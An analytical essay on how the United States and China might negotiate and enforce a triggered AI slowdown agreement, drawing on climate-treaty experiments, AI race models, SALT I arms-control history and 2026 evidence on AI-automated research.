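In 1985 the economists Geoffrey Brennan and James Buchanan wrote about a "veil of uncertainty" facing people who choose long-lasting rules. These people know who they are but cannot tell how the rules will affect them over many years, so they have a selfish reason to prefer rules they could accept in any position. The political scientist Oran Young (1989) used the idea in *The politics of international regime formation* to help explain why states manage to set up shared rules for some cross-border problems and fail with others.

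Suppose, with invented numbers, that whichever state is ahead when a matched slowdown begins gains 40 from it and the other state loses 10. A state with an even chance of being ahead expects to gain 15, so it signs. A state that gives itself a 10 per cent chance expects to lose 5, so it refuses. China is probably closer to the second position, given outside estimates that it is six to eight months behind. Some uncertainty about who will be ahead remains, since a new method could put either country in front, and there would be more of it in a treaty that lasted decades. But it helps agreement much less than it would have before anyone had a lead.

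*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models a similar effect for superintelligence. Each state either pauses or races, and racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. When the states know what capability they need to build superintelligence, the outcome of the race is nearly fixed, which might encourage a confident front-runner to race. When they don't know, neither can be sure of winning, which could make even the leader more willing to pause.

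### How an uncertain threshold undermines cooperation

The economist Scott Barrett developed the opposing argument in his work on climate treaties. In an invented example, two states avoid a catastrophe if their combined restraint reaches a certain total. Each state loses 1 for every unit of restraint it provides, and would lose 9 in the catastrophe.

First, suppose both states know that avoiding the loss takes 10 units. If State A provides 5, State B does best to provide 5 as well, because providing only 4 would save it 1 but lose it 9. But if A provides nothing, B would have to provide all 10 to avoid losing 9, so it provides nothing either. This is a coordination problem, because each state is willing to do its part if it expects the other to do the same. A treaty can create that expectation without threatening anyone because, as Barrett puts it, "nature herself enforces" the agreement.

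Now suppose the necessary amount could be anything from 5 to 15 units, with every value equally likely. The states can make themselves safe by providing 7.5 each, which is still better than losing 9. But each unit now changes the chance of catastrophe by only 10 percentage points. If A provides one unit less, it saves 1 and its expected loss rises by 0.9. The same is true of the next unit, so A keeps cutting until it provides nothing. B reasons the same way, and both lose 9. This is a prisoner's dilemma, because each state does better by providing nothing, whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if each provided 7.5.

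A narrower range restores cooperation. If the necessary amount lies between 8 and 12, each unit changes the chance of catastrophe by 25 percentage points, so a state that cuts one unit saves 1 and loses 2.25. The dividing line in this example is a range of 9 units, the loss from catastrophe divided by the cost of a unit. Uncertainty about how bad the catastrophe would be has no such effect. If the loss could be anything from 6 to 12, the average is still 9, and a state that decides by the average loss makes the same choice.

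### The experiments

In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) tested the theory on 400 students in Germany, who played in groups of ten and weren't told that the game was about climate. Each player could buy ten poker chips at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip the group bought paid €0.05 to each member. If the group bought too few, each member lost €15. Players first proposed a group target and pledged a personal contribution, both nonbinding, and then chose once how many chips to buy.

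When players knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups succeeded. In the other two, a single player gave far less than promised. All ten groups succeeded when they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. Catastrophe occurred in all 20 groups that knew only that the threshold lay between 100 and 200. Ten of those groups faced a fixed loss, and they pledged about 158 chips on average but bought 77. If everyone had bought all 20 chips, each player would have left with €30, compared with €16 if nobody had contributed.

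In the next experiment, reported in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) tested how narrow the range had to be. A player in this game who holds back a €1 chip saves 95 cents, because contributing it would have returned 5 cents. The dividing line is the €15 loss divided by €0.95, or 15.8 chips. They compared ranges on either side of that line, with ten groups for each range.

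| Chips needed | Width of range | Groups that made sure of avoiding the loss | Players who gave at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 150 | 0 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 10 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 20 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 30 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 100 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

To succeed, groups needed to know the threshold to within about 3 per cent either way. At 7 per cent either way, none succeeded. The results in the first and last rows match those of 2012 so closely that they probably come from the same groups, which would leave 30 new groups as the evidence for the dividing line. Still, behaviour changed where the theory had predicted it would.

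Uncertainty about the threshold did less harm in a game with more rounds. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025), groups of six contributed over ten rounds and saw each other's choices after each one. With a known threshold of $120, groups had a 90 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. When the threshold could be anywhere from $0 to $240, they still had a 42 per cent chance. Halfway through, some groups received a surprise warning that narrowed the range. Narrowing it to 30 per cent either side of $120 did not help. Narrowing it to 10 per cent raised the chance to 61 per cent, but with so few groups this could have been luck.

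Even after the better warning, most groups aimed for the middle of the range. Only two in ten gave the $132 that would have made them safe, or $22 a player instead of $20. A government that receives better evidence about AI might similarly plan for the most likely danger point and leave no margin for an earlier one.

### What rivals know about each other

Models of AI races add a further unknown, the rival's progress. In *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and each can improve its chances by skimping on safety. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which builds on this model, describes its three versions, in which teams know nobody's capability, only their own, or everyone's. According to *Racing to the Precipice*, the danger increases as teams know more about capabilities. A team that knows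 it is slightly behind can see that dropping a few precautions would put it in front, and the leader can see this too.

An experiment with human players gives this some support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) links risk-taking to a player's position in the race. But the finding came from exploratory analysis, and the risks fell only on the player who took them.

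*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) finds that some information makes a race safer. In its model, two firms keep developing a technology until each decides to stop for good, and the risk behaves as if disaster strikes when the leading firm crosses an unknown point. If each firm immediately sees when the other stops, neither goes beyond the level at which it would stop if its rival had already stopped there for good, because a firm that stops at that level knows that its rival will see it and stop too. This result contrasts with the failure that Barrett's theory might lead one to expect.

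The two models disagree partly because they concern different information. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams can learn how capable their rivals are, and each team chooses its level of safety once. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, firms can learn whether a rival has stopped, and respond. A triggered agreement would involve both kinds of information. Monthly reports of automation could encourage the state that is behind to take risks, while monitoring during the slowdown would reassure both states. The parties could reduce the incentive to take risks by sending their figures to a commission that announces only whether the milestone has been reached.

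Even with fast detection, a firm may keep racing if it suspects that its rival will never stop. With very little trust, both firms race until disaster. With moderate trust, they might stop together immediately or race forever, depending on what each expects the other to do. With high trust, firms that are both willing to stop almost always do.

Better monitoring can make cooperation harder at first, because a firm may prefer to keep going until it has confirmed that its rival has stopped, and faster news reduces the disadvantage of waiting. In one illustration, firms can agree to stop together when news travels slowly, even though each gives its rival only about an 8 per cent chance of being willing to stop. The 8 per cent is low because the assumed risk of disaster is very high. As detection gets faster, the agreement breaks down, and cooperation becomes possible again only when detection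 is about four times as fast as it was at the point of breakdown. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 468*, concluded from the paper that a slowdown needs trust and tools for verification. That seems right, but governments should not assume that every small improvement in monitoring helps.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model firms that can change speed at any time instead of stopping for good. Safety research advances at a steady, known rate, and disaster becomes possible once the leading firm's capabilities get ahead of it. Firms race when the risk is low, but keep pace with safety research without outside enforcement when it is high. At intermediate risk, either outcome can sustain itself, so an agreement could determine which one occurs by shaping what each firm expects the others to do.

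When two firms are equally advanced, keeping pace is at least as profitable as racing if the yearly risk is at least (1 − *g*) × *k*, where *g* is the speed of safety research as a fraction of the firms' top speed and *k* is the yearly growth in each firm's profits when both race. If safety research moves at half speed and profits would grow by 20 per cent, the risk must be at least 10 per cent a year. Faster safety research lowers this threshold. Hidden capabilities make cooperation harder, because a firm that keeps its newest systems internal can build a larger lead before its rival responds. In the model, everyone knows where the safe level is, but for AI that level is uncertain.

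### What carries over to states

Students playing once for about €30 are poor stand-ins for governments. They were anonymous and equal, and they could not inspect or punish each other. States can, which should make cooperation easier than in the 2012 game. But the students knew the odds of every possible threshold, and nobody knows them for AI. The danger from AI might also increase gradually, with no threshold, in which case a group that did slightly too little would face slightly more risk instead of sudden ruin. The finding that probably applies best to AI agreements is that people do less when a small reduction in effort seems unlikely to make the difference.

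A trigger cannot remove this problem by itself, because negotiators choose where to set it. Nothing terrible has to happen when the share of a developer's research led by its AI rises from 49 to 51 per cent. Climate negotiators chose such a line in 2009, when the Copenhagen Accord adopted a limit of 2 degrees of warming and attributed it to "the scientific view" (Barrett and Dannenberg 2013). Barrett and Dannenberg (2012) suggest that negotiators wanted a scientific number because a political one would not be credible. But scientists had not agreed that danger began at 2 degrees, and within a year negotiators were discussing 1.5. Countries' pledges virtually guaranteed that they would miss the 2-degree target.

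A chosen line can restore coordination if the parties themselves penalise crossing it. In the example where safety takes between 5 and 15 units, the treaty could require 7.5 from each state. A state that provided nothing would save 7.5 but add a 75 per cent chance of losing 9, an average loss of 6.75. Its net gain would be only 0.75, so any larger penalty would deter it. The ozone treaty penalised countries that stayed out by restricting trade with them. For AI, the penalty might simply be that the other state stops holding back. In the example, that would make catastrophe certain and leave the cheating state worse off, provided the other state notices in time.

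A trigger can also set a time for both states to act. In *Racing to Ruin*, stopping together at a known date generally takes less trust than stopping first and hoping the rival follows. Hurlstone and colleagues describe an earlier climate game in which a halfway target modestly improved groups' chances of reaching the final target, although those groups knew the final threshold.

A milestone trigger works only if both states agree on when the milestone has been reached. Suppose the milestone is a share of one half, and honest raters could put the same developer's share anywhere from 40 to 60 per cent. Anthropic's share rose by about 25 points in roughly half a year, so at that pace the states could argue for five months about whether the slowdown should have started. A fixed calendar date would avoid this argument, but it might arrive long before the danger or after it.

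## How rivals would bargain over the trigger

If honest raters could argue for five months about whether a milestone has been reached, governments that stand to gain or lose from the answer could argue for longer. The definition of the milestone determines which of two rival states slows down first, how far apart they are when they slow down, and whose laboratories inspectors can visit. Each government will therefore judge a definition both by how well it tracks the danger and by how it affects that government's own position.

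### What the leader and the follower want

Suppose State A is eight months ahead of State B, and capability doubles every four months, so A leads by two doublings. In this example, a state's pace halves once the trigger binds it, so each doubling then takes eight months. The treaty could have one world trigger, which binds both states when any developer reaches the milestone, or a trigger for each state, which binds that state only when one of its own developers reaches it.

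| | One world trigger | One trigger per state |
|---|---|---|
| A slows down | Month 0 | Month 0 |
| B slows down | Month 0 | Month 8 |
| A's lead in capability once both have slowed | Two doublings | One doubling |
| A's lead in time once both have slowed | 16 months | 8 months |

A's own progress is the same under either trigger, so the choice affects only its position relative to B. With separate triggers, B runs at full speed for eight months while A runs at half speed. This halves the gap in capability, so A will want the world trigger and B will want separate ones. B can reasonably argue that its systems are not yet dangerous when A's reach the milestone, and A can reasonably reply that B might steal or copy A's models and become dangerous sooner than B's own research would suggest.

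They will also disagree about whether the trigger should come early or late, and each side's preference will depend on whether the gap between them is narrowing or widening. Suppose A leads by eight months' progress and B gains one month every quarter. A world trigger that fires today would preserve the full lead, while one that fires in a year would preserve only four months of it, so A wants it early and B wants it late. If A instead expects chip controls to lengthen its lead, as IFP hopes they will for the United States, A would prefer a later trigger and B an earlier one. A government's position on timing may therefore reveal more to the other side about its forecast of the race than about how worried it is.

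A "late" trigger, such as AI doing all of the research, could be reached at very different dates. Leaders of OpenAI and Anthropic have said this could happen as early as 2028. IFP also cites a simple forecasting model by METR in which AI does more than 99 per cent of the tasks by 2032.

The two governments may not agree on who is behind. Li Yan directs the technology and cybersecurity institute at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a Beijing think tank. In *中美AI博弈* (2026), an article for the Hong Kong outlet HK01, she writes that China and the United States are at the same stage of development. Donald Trump has claimed that the United States leads by at least a year. This disagreement could make signing easier. If A thinks that a world trigger locks in its advantage and B thinks that it locks in a tie, both can be satisfied with the same text. The first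 joint evaluation would then cause trouble by showing one of them that it was wrong.

### Measures that expose one side more than the other

Any measure used for the trigger would also reveal information about each side's systems. According to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, Chinese developers increasingly release the weights of their models, while leading American developers such as Anthropic do not. Tests of released models would therefore give a fairly full picture of B's capabilities but only a partial one of A's, because A's best system might run inside a company for months before anyone outside could test it. B would want the treaty to count internal systems, and A would object that giving B's experts access to them would endanger its lead.

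Counting chips has the opposite effect. A knows roughly what its own companies have bought, and much of that information is public. B's developers may hold chips that they obtained despite A's export controls, and an honest declaration would show A where those controls are failing. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to look for this kind of evasion, along with breaches of commitments on risk. B would have to assume that A would use a safety declaration for trade enforcement. It would help if A promised not to, but I doubt B would put much weight on that promise unless A also relaxed the controls somewhat.

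IFP thinks the secrecy problem is manageable for general technical measures, because most leading companies in both countries probably understand them already. It makes an exception for recent breakthroughs that foreign companies don't yet know about. That exception seems reasonable, but it would often cover a trigger for research automation, because a sudden jump in the pace of a company's research is good evidence that the company has found something new. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo makes the related point that how long the US–China incident channel lasts will depend on how well it protects sensitive information.

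The states may also want to measure different dangers. In September 2026 China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, published an article about AI that focused on political security, according to Mint's *As Trump dismisses AI fears, China calls them ‘fearmongering’*. He warned of deepfake videos of senior officials, foreign espionage and cheaper cyberattacks, which he partly blamed on American models. A government with those fears might see little use in a milestone for automated research and ask for one about disinformation instead. The American side would probably interpret that as a request to help with censorship.

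China also has reason to distrust any definition written in the United States without its input. China Daily, a state newspaper, described September's calls for coordination among American companies as "a club whose membership rules have been drafted before the guest list is announced". China might reject even a good definition if Anthropic wrote it, because Anthropic's chief executive wants to preserve the American lead.

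### The "heavy" missile in SALT I

In May 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed an interim agreement on offensive missiles as part of SALT I. It froze the number of land-based intercontinental missile launchers and banned converting launchers for "light" missiles into launchers for modern "heavy" ones, but it did not define "heavy". The Americans cared a great deal about this rule because only the Soviet Union was deploying modern heavy missiles, which could carry many warheads.

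The American negotiators asked for a definition of a heavy missile, but the Soviet side refused. The United States then declared unilaterally that it would treat a missile as heavy if its volume was "significantly greater" than that of the largest light missile then in service, the Soviet SS-11. The two sides did agree that a missile silo's dimensions could grow by no more than 10 to 15 per cent. That limit still allowed a silo's volume to grow by about 50 per cent, if it was made 15 per cent wider and 15 per cent deeper.

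The Soviet Union was already developing the SS-19 to replace the SS-11, and began deploying it in the mid-1970s. The SS-19 was about 50 percent larger than the SS-11 and could carry several times the payload. Some American politicians called the deployment a violation. The Carter administration told Congress in 1978 that it wasn't, because a US statement could not bind a government that had refused to agree to it.

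SALT II, signed in 1979, finally defined a heavy missile as one whose launch weight or payload exceeded that of the heaviest light missile either side had deployed at the time of signing, the SS-19. The Americans had wanted to exclude the SS-19 in 1972, but it now set the upper limit for light missiles. The United States never ratified SALT II, although both sides largely kept to its limits for several years. The START treaty of 1991 replaced the comparison with fixed thresholds of 106,000 kilograms at launch or 4,350 kilograms of payload, which were close to the SS-19's own.

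I draw two lessons for AI from this, though it is only one case and "heavy" set a limit on weapons rather than bringing an agreed obligation into effect. First, a government will resist a definition that would cover something it is already building. Satellites and radar could observe a missile on a test range, but the AI equivalent would be an unreleased model, which the other side might not know exists. Second, once a system is in service, negotiators tend to set the threshold just above it, so the earliest definition is likely to be the strictest one available.

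Vague adverbs are still common in proposed rules. The AI Incident Reporting Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in June 2026, would require reports about internal models able to "materially accelerate or automate" AI research, including in ways that could "significantly compress timelines". A domestic regulator can tell companies what "materially" means and fine them if they ignore that definition. States A and B would have no such regulator, so using these terms in their agreement would raise the same problem as "significantly greater".

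Existing compute thresholds suggest the same upward pressure. Scholefield and colleagues note that the European Union's AI Act sets its threshold for the most capable general-purpose models at 10^25 FLOP, and that Joe Biden's executive order used 10^26. Treaty advocates mostly propose lower figures, but they don't have to win acceptance from the companies those figures would cover.

### Five triggers and the evidence of 2026

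Suppose the two states had signed early in 2026 and chosen one of five triggers. By December, would it have fired?

On Anthropic's figures, a trigger set at AI leading a quarter of one developer's research was met in August, when the share was 26 per cent. A rival could object that a margin of one percentage point is well within the error of any such rating. It is unclear whether the share has since reached one half. It would get there in February 2027 if it kept rising by about 4 points a month, but it got there around the end of September if it kept multiplying at the rate that took it from about 1 per cent to 26 per cent in half a year. Such multiplication can't continue for long, since a share can't exceed 100 per cent, but the possibility shows that a rival can learn little about the current share from one published figure.

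One possible trigger is that AI doubles the speed of progress. Anthropic's system card of September 2026 found no sustained doubling, but METR's inspection found that progress was about twice as fast as before and that AI was responsible for roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration. On METR's figures, whether the trigger has been met depends on its wording. If the pace has to double and AI has to be the main cause, it has been met. If AI alone has to double the pace, it has not, because 80 per cent of the extra speed brings progress to only 1.8 times the old rate. METR's uncertainty range for the pace due to AI alone is about 1.2 to 2.6 times the old rate. On Anthropic's published estimate of 1.7 times, neither version has been met.

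A speed trigger would also need the words "because of AI" to protect B, which could otherwise set it off by copying, without automating any research. If B closed half of an eight-month gap in a year, it would make sixteen months' worth of progress in twelve, a third faster than the frontier.

If the trigger were a time horizon of 16 hours, the two states could disagree by a year and a half about when it was reached, even if both cited METR. METR's readings for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol run from 11.3 hours to more than 270. If time horizons double every four months, the low reading puts the model two months short of the milestone and the high one puts it about 16 months past. Later reports that the best models can finish a task that takes a working week suggest that they have since reached the milestone, but OpenAI's figures for real research tasks suggest that they are still far from it.

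An agreement could take effect when AI progress breaks from the trend in Epoch AI's capability index. As of August 2026, Epoch had found no recent speed-up, so this trigger had not fired. Anthropic's own benchmarking had suggested a speed-up, but the parties to a treaty that named Epoch's index could ignore that result. The weakness of this trigger is that it would fire late. Suppose the index normally rises by one point a month and new models score within three points of the trend line. If growth doubled, the best model would take more than three months to leave that range, and a cautious commission would want to see a few more models before calling it a break.

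The trigger could be a developer's own declaration that it has reached a milestone. OpenAI announced in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", meaning a system that can do well-defined research tasks of a few days under human direction. A treaty that used that phrase as its trigger would have taken effect the same day. Yet in October OpenAI's agents still failed most tasks that take a person four to eight hours. Both statements might be true, since a company can choose which tasks to count as well defined. A declaration therefore shows what the company is willing to say, which may differ from what its system can do.

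| Trigger | Fired by December 2026? | Whose evidence | How easily a rival could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI leads a quarter of research | Yes, narrowly | Anthropic | Only with access to its work records |
| AI doubles the speed of progress | Disputed | Anthropic, and METR using Anthropic's data | Only with access to internal models |
| 16-hour time horizon | Disputed | METR; OpenAI for real work | Could repeat tests on released models |
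| Break in Epoch's trend | No, as of August | Epoch | Easily |
| A developer's declaration | Yes | OpenAI | At once, by reading it |

The measures at the bottom of the table are easy to check but track the danger poorly. Epoch's index responds late and omits whatever companies keep private, while a declaration may be marketing. Training compute, which outsiders can also count, is a poor measure of the danger too. The measures at the top track the danger much more closely, but they rely on reports from the company being measured.

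IFP divides the skills needed for AI research into software engineering and research taste, or judging which experiments are worth running. Outsiders can test the engineering reasonably well, but the best evidence on taste comes from Anthropic. It reported that its models improved results on an open problem in AI safety by 97 per cent, against 23 per cent for two human researchers with a similar time budget of five to seven days. Two researchers are a very small comparison group, and a rival government would also have to believe that Anthropic had not picked a problem that suited its models.

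Combining all five triggers would not remove the bargaining, because the states would have to agree on how many must fire, and each can work out which rule suits it. Requiring any one trigger would have started a slowdown by August. Requiring all five would not have started one yet. Requiring at least three would make the result depend on the two disputed triggers, so the states would be arguing about METR's error bars again.

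### What is missing from China

All the evidence in the table comes from American companies and American evaluators. Chinese developers do not appear to publish comparable figures on the share of their research that AI leads. They have expressed ambitions, but the two remarks quoted here don't show how far either company has got. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Zhipu, a Chinese developer, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and that Tencent's chief AI scientist calls recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

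China has people who could help supply the numbers. *AI Safety in China*, the newsletter of Concordia AI, a safety research group based in Beijing and Singapore, reported in August 2026 that the risk indices on the group's monitoring platform had risen severalfold as multiple models crossed a key threshold. These indices don't measure research automation, but a group that already evaluates frontier models independently could probably learn to measure it, though it would need access to company records. CNA notes that China has not proposed putting independent monitors inside AI companies, and relies instead on duties for developers, state-backed standards and outside testing.

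The gap in the data would distort a real treaty. With a single worldwide trigger, a slowdown would almost certainly start because of something an American company had published. American companies would notice this, and Anthropic could delay the slowdown by publishing less. With a separate trigger for each state, China's might never fire, whatever its developers were doing, because nobody would have a figure to apply it to. Both problems are reasons to require all developers above a certain size to report in the same format from the first day. The duty would be modest, but China would have to disclose more than its companies do today, and what American companies now disclose voluntarily would become an obligation to a rival.

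### How the parties could game it

The measured share of research led by AI can change a great deal even when the research itself does not. A developer might have 100 pieces of work, with AI leading 60 that would each take a person an hour and people leading 40 that take ten hours each. AI would then lead 60 per cent of the research if the treaty counted pieces, but only 13 per cent if it counted hours. A developer that wanted to stay below half would report hours. If the treaty required it to count pieces, the developer could merge the small jobs into a few large ones. It could also require an employee to make one more decision in each project, so that the AI no longer "leads" it on paper.

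Some of the measures IFP wants companies to disclose would be harder to manipulate. One is the ratio of computing power used for AI-designed experiments to that used for human-designed ones. An inspector can check the total against the electricity bill, but would have to rely on records to tell who designed each experiment. Another is how the number of human research staff changes relative to the use of AI. Payrolls are difficult to fake for long, although a company can keep people on while they do less and less.

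Developers could also manipulate test scores. Scholefield and colleagues point out that changing the prompt can significantly alter a system's performance, so a developer could run the agreed test with a mediocre prompt and truthfully report a low score. It would help if the evaluators chose the prompts and tools and had time to try to improve them, though developers would dislike paying for that time.

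The follower can cheat in the other direction. In the invented agreement, the duties start when AI leads half of the research at any one developer in either state. A ten-person start-up might reach that level easily because it has few staff and no large experiments. State B could find or set up such a company and report the milestone in order to slow A down. A minimum size for developers would prevent this, and it could sensibly be set in compute, since inspectors can count chips. The treaty would then use compute, which is easy to check, to decide which developers count, and keep AI's share of the research, which fits the milestone better, as the test of whether they have reached it. A large developer might respond by splitting its research among subsidiaries that each fall below the minimum, so the rule would have to treat companies under common control as one developer.

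### A vote, a panel or a notice

The same evidence can lead to different results depending on who judges it. In the earlier worked example, a slowdown means a loss of 20 for each party and averts a loss of 50 if the danger is real. Suppose A's commissioners, who are reluctant to slow down, vote yes in 60 per cent of cases where the danger is real and 5 per cent of cases where it is not. B's commissioners would like A to slow down, so they vote yes in 90 per cent and 40 per cent. A neutral panel, which votes yes in 80 per cent and 10 per cent, is right more often than either. These rates are invented, and the calculation assumes that the two sides' votes are independent.

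If both states must vote yes, the duties start in 54 per cent of the cases with danger and 2 per cent of those without. If either can start them by giving notice, the figures are 96 per cent and 43 per cent.

| Party | Chance of danger | Both must vote yes | Neutral panel | Notice by either state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptic | 5% | +0.4 | −0.7 | −6.7 |
| Worried party | 60% | +9.6 | +13.6 | +13.8 |

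The sceptic would sign only if it had a veto. The worried party would do well under any of the three options, but it gives up about 4 by accepting the veto. Letting either state trigger the agreement by notice is barely better for the worried party than the panel, and it is terrible for the sceptic because the worried party would give notice so freely. I think demanding it would be a poor use of bargaining power.

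A better panel would be worth more to both than a different rule. If the panel's rate of false alarms fell from 10 to 4 per cent, the agreement would be worth about 0.4 to the sceptic, the same as with a veto, and about 14.1 to the worried party, more than under any of the rules in the table. This improvement would require money, access, time for repeated tests, and comparable evidence from both sides. If the panel read the internal records of A's developers but only the press releases of B's, it would make many more mistakes about B, and A could fairly complain.

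Rivals would disagree about what counts as a false alarm. If the quarter-share trigger had started a slowdown in August, a sceptic could have pointed to Epoch's unbroken trend as proof that nothing was happening, and a worried government could have answered with METR's findings from inside Anthropic. They would have had to settle this while developers were losing money every week. Negotiators would therefore be wise to specify in the treaty what evidence ends a slowdown as well as what starts one.

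### Changing the definition later

Any definition will need revision, and advocates of compute thresholds already plan for it. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, think such thresholds may need changing "every couple of months". Domestic laws delegate revision to an official or agency, but two rival states have no such authority above them. The EU's AI Act leaves revision to the EU AI Office, Biden's order left it to the secretary of commerce, and a Californian bill that the governor vetoed would have left it to a state agency.

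Even the meaning of a threshold can change. Researchers disagree about whether training compute should include only a model's initial training or also later work to improve it, and some would add the computing used to run it. A state whose developers have moved most of their effort into the later stages would prefer the definition that counts only initial training. Adding other metrics may do little to resolve the disagreement. Heim and Koessler consider a model's architecture hard to quantify, and say there is no objective or standard way to measure the quality of training data. The campaign group PauseAI proposed including capabilities expected to exceed those of GPT-4, but noted that such a threshold might be hard to enforce.

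The bigger danger is a last-minute revision. Suppose the share at A's leading developer is 42 per cent and rising by 4 points a month. It will reach the 50 per cent milestone in two months, so A will look for technical reasons to raise the milestone to 60 per cent, and some of them may be right. If every revision took effect six months after the states agreed on it, A could not use one to escape an imminent trigger. The delay would also slow corrections, so the parties might allow faster changes to the tests, where errors are common, and keep the delay for the milestone itself.

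The bargaining also depends on what happens if the states can't agree on a revised definition. If the old definition stays in force, the state that benefits from its flaws has no reason to negotiate, and if it lapses, the same is true of the state that wants no slowdown. The neutral panel could instead choose between the two sides' final proposals, which would at least give each side a reason to submit a moderate one.

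Consulting foreign developers before the negotiations would be easier than any of this. IFP recommends that the US testing agency, CAISI, take public comments on its guidelines for automated research from foreign AI companies as well as American ones. Chinese developers could then object to a definition while it was only a draft guideline, and American officials would learn which objections to expect from Beijing.

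### Liu Chong's case against a single red line

Liu Chong, a Chinese analyst who directs CICIR's centre for science, technology and strategy, has questioned whether the states should look for a single threshold at all. In late September 2026, soon after the summit between Trump and Xi Jinping, he proposed that the two countries begin by building a common language for AI risks. *AI 기술 패권 경쟁속 중국* (Newspim, 2026), a South Korean account of the South China Morning Post's report on his proposal, describes CICIR as linked to China's Ministry of State Security. Liu's views are therefore probably acceptable to the government, but they are not a negotiating position.

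Liu argues that AI is changing too fast for anyone to draw a clear line between safe and dangerous. Instead of an abstract red line, he wants a dynamic system in which the level of the response changes with the level of risk. He would put mutual understanding ahead of a comprehensive set of rules, particularly for superintelligence, where the risks are changing quickly. Governments, companies and researchers would share terms and standards for three judgements:

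- how much independent action by an AI system counts as dangerous autonomy
- which kinds of model behaviour count as a security incident
- when growing risk means that developers should slow or stop training.

The last of these is a trigger, though Liu prefers another name for it. He objects to making everything depend on one fixed line. He would also keep the arrangement separate from the wider competition, so that it could survive if the rivalry got worse. Neither country would have to share its core technology or model parameters, or adopt the other's industrial policy. He does want American companies to take the lead in disclosing risks, because so many of the most advanced American models are closed. That request reflects the follower's interest in having the leader disclose more of its work.

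肖, 孙 and colleagues (2026) report in *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* that Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution have held 14 dialogues on AI and international security since October 2019, and that each side has published three reports on AI terms. According to the Tsinghua group, this work on a shared vocabulary has improved understanding. It has not produced a definition that either government has adopted as a trigger, though that was never quite its purpose.

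A graduated response would appeal to a sceptical state mainly because false alarms would do less harm. If a false alarm set off only the lowest step, such as notification and joint tests, and the experts then found nothing, the sceptic in the worked example would lose 5 instead of 20. It could then tolerate false alarms in about 32 per cent of the cases where there was no danger, up from 8 per cent. The parties could therefore set the lowest step early and base it on a crude measure. They would also have less to gain from gaming any one threshold, since crossing it would have smaller consequences.

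The weakness of Liu's system is that states can adjust the response for political reasons as well as for risk. If they decide at each step how serious the risk is and what to do about it, they have only agreed to a series of negotiations, and A can argue for the mildest response every time. IEA members accepted similar flexibility when they replaced automatic oil sharing with consultation, though they at least had stockpiles to release. To prevent repeated negotiation, Liu's system would need fixed duties at each level. For instance, notification could start when AI leads a quarter of a developer's research, joint tests at 40 per cent, and a slowdown at 50 per cent if the tests find acceleration. The states would still have to bargain over each of these red lines.

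Views within CICIR differ on this. In the same month, Li Yan wrote that healthy competition should include a multilateral framework that caps its intensity or draws "red lines". She also suggested that the two countries notify each other of major AI incidents and rehearse extreme scenarios together. The rehearsals could also test a draft definition of the trigger. Officials could apply it to the evidence on a model such as GPT-5.6 Sol and see whether they reach the same finding, without anyone having to slow down as a result.

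## Whether states would comply once the trigger fires

States may sign in good faith, but reaching the milestone both triggers their duties and raises the reward for ignoring them, because a few months of unmatched progress are worth much more once AI can do the research. Suppose that States A and B have agreed on how to define the milestone, and a neutral panel finds that one of A's developers has reached it. Until then, the two governments have had to do little more than submit monthly reports. Now A's government must order its best laboratories to slow down just as their AI systems take on half of the research, and it must rely on B to slow down too.

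This is a commitment problem, in which a promise that both sides want today will not be in one side's interest to keep later. Most treaties have some version of it, but it is severe in triggered agreements because they delay the first real sacrifice until the temptation to break the agreement is highest. Parties to a treaty that limits missiles from the first day can see each other give something up while the stakes are still moderate. A and B, by contrast, would reach the milestone without either having seen the other make any sacrifice under the agreement.

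### Bargaining and enforcement

*Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation* (Fearon 1998) treats cooperation between states as two successive problems. States first bargain over which of several possible deals to adopt. They then have to enforce the deal, although each could gain temporarily by breaking it.

Patience makes an agreement easier to enforce but harder to reach. A state that cares about the distant future has more to lose if cooperation collapses, so it is less tempted to cheat. It also has more reason to hold out for better terms, since it will live with them for a long time. In Fearon's example, two states argue over a deal that is 20 per cent better for whichever one wins, and they discount the future by 10 per cent a year. In the least efficient outcome of his model, they take a year on average to agree, and they would take two years if they discounted by 5 per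 cent.

States that expect no deal to be enforceable have no reason to bargain seriously, and Fearon thinks they may sign something vague for political purposes. It would therefore be slightly worrying if two governments signed a triggered AI agreement quickly and easily, and more reassuring if they argued at length over inspections. A quick signing could mean that both think the milestone is remote, or that neither expects to comply.

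Governments keep most of the treaties they sign. Fearon quotes the legal scholars Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes, who argue that governments would not put so much effort into treaties unless they expected to be bound by them. He replies that there is a selection effect, because states mostly negotiate seriously where they already expect to be able to monitor and enforce the result. A good average record is therefore weak evidence about whether states would meet a far more demanding obligation than usual.

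### The repeated game

Suppose two states each decide every three months whether to keep slowing down or to race. A state gets *R* if both slow down, *P* if both race, and *T* if it races while the other slows down. Once a state sees the other cheat, it races from then on.

Let *w* be the weight a state puts on the future, meaning the value of a benefit next quarter as a fraction of the same benefit now. Keeping the promise is worth *R* every quarter, or *R*/(1 − *w*) in total. Cheating is worth *T* once and *P* every quarter after that, or *T* + *wP*/(1 − *w*). Keeping the promise is at least as good when

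*w* ≥ (*T* − *R*)/(*T* − *P*).

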